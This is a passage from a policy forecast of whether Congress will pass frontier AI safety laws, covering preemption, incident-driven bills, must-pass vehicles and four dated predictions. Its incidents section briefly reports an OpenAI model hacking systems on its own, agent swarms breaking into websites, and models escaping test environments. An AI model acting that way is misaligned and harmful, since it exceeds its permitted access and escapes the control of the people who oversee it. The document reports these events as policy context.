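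The July bill narrowed preemption to new state duties on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It targeted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois measure. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The change helped win over Public Knowledge, a technology consumer group, whose endorsement appears in a statement on Capitol Releases.

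Other groups wanted more, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. The coalition's minimum terms were binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. Public Knowledge also signed the letter, so its support for the July bill doesn't mean it was happy with preemption.

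Trahan's revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws, and Obernolte is no longer a sponsor, though Trahan has said they are still talking. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, had praised the July version for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". The bill went from three formal Republican sponsors to none. The revision may have lost Obernolte's support for other reasons, but the lack of preemption is the obvious one.

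A deal based on the July terms is still possible. Companies would get one set of rules on reporting and audits, and Democrats would get duties that apply in all 50 states. But Democrats would risk preemption outlasting those duties. Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no section on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually keep the rest of a statute, so a company that defeated the federal audit rule might still be exempt from state audit rules. A future Congress could also cut the enforcing agency's funding while leaving preemption in place. Negotiators could reduce both risks by making preemption lapse whenever the federal duties do.

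### Pressure from the incidents of 2026

AI incidents influenced when lawmakers pushed several of these bills. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connected the Lieu and Moran bill to an "unprecedented" hack by an OpenAI model acting on its own. When Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote in September, they cited swarms of AI agents that had broken into public websites. That month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. In November, Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

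So far these events have produced more bills than laws. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left for six weeks. The incidents that sponsors cite involve hacked systems and escapes from tests, which opponents can dismiss more easily than deaths. Companies also responded with their own promises, which gave Johnson something to praise instead of a bill.

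A larger disaster could overturn the ranking. Congress passed earlier mandates after a visible harm, when it already had a remedy and an agency already had experts. AI policy now has both the remedy and the experts. The effect would depend heavily on the kind of disaster. An agent that its developer could not stop would help the kill-switch bill, while the theft of a model's weights would help security rules, which are only a small part of most current proposals. After a disaster in which AI killed many Americans, the chance of mandatory testing within a year might rise from 20% to well over half, though licensing would remain less likely than not. The Commerce Department could also restrict models overnight with export controls, which might satisfy voters before Congress passed a bill.

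Laws passed in response to crises don't always restrain anyone. Solender noted that crises are the most common occasion for bipartisan action and gave three examples from 2021 and 2022. Two of them, a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law and a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, mainly spent money. The third was the first major gun safety law in decades.

### Riding on a must-pass bill

The provisions at the top of the table are the most likely to pass as part of must-pass bills. A few lines in a spending law can fund CAISI, and the fiscal 2028 defense bill could establish it in statute by late 2027. Negotiators could add incident reporting to the defense bill if the leaders of the commerce committees agreed, which is more likely under the new chairs than it was in 2025. Adding a power to halt models or a liability rule would probably put too many of a bill's votes at risk.

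Controls on chip exports may become law sooner than any duty on model developers. Hashim and colleagues describe angry hearings in early December about Nvidia chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Members of both parties criticized Nvidia's chief executive, and more hearings are likely once Democrats take over. The scandal strengthens the case for the chip bills already being considered for the defense act. It could also draw committee time and public attention away from proposals for model testing.

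### Is the pattern already breaking?

There is some good evidence that forecasts based on past laws are too pessimistic. By December 2026, none of the three most comprehensive bills preempted stronger state laws, and all three let the government block a model. A year earlier, Congress was mainly arguing over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The companies are asking for some kind of statute, and two Republicans, Maloy and Moran, have sponsored strict legislation. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that AI leaders should expect "some congressional action on safety" and prepare their internal controls now.

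Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, is more doubtful. He replied to Amodei on X, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Neither he nor O'Connor gave a probability.

The new bills' strict terms are weaker evidence of what will become law than they seem. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before it would expire, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft on which Beyer is seeking comments. Sponsors can propose strict rules when no vote is near, as Mayhew's account of position taking would predict. Better evidence will come when a committee has to choose between a strict bill with one Republican supporter and a milder one with ten. State legislators in California, New York and Colorado all ended up with the milder version.

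Even so, what members are willing to sponsor changed a lot within months. That change is the main reason to give incident reporting a 45% chance of becoming law, rather than the roughly 20% it would get based on history alone.

### Four dated predictions

1. By noon on January 3, 2027, Congress will not have passed any law that requires frontier developers to test models, hire auditors or report safety incidents (97%). Such a duty in any enacted law, including the fiscal 2027 defense act, would refute this.
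2. By July 31, 2027, the House Energy and Commerce Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee will have approved a bill that requires frontier developers to report incidents or publish safety frameworks (75%). The prediction fails if neither committee has done so, which would suggest that Cruz and Johnson were less of an obstacle than they seemed.
3. By December 31, 2027, a federal law will have established CAISI or a successor by name, and no federal law will require testing before release (55%). A testing mandate that came first would be a serious blow to the view that Congress builds capacity before it constrains anyone. If Congress did neither, the prediction would also fail, but for a less interesting reason.
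4. If Congress enacts any safety mandate for frontier developers by January 3, 2029, the first one will include incident reporting and will not include licensing (80%). A first mandate that required government approval for each release, or that left out reporting, would refute this. If no mandate passes, the prediction remains untested.
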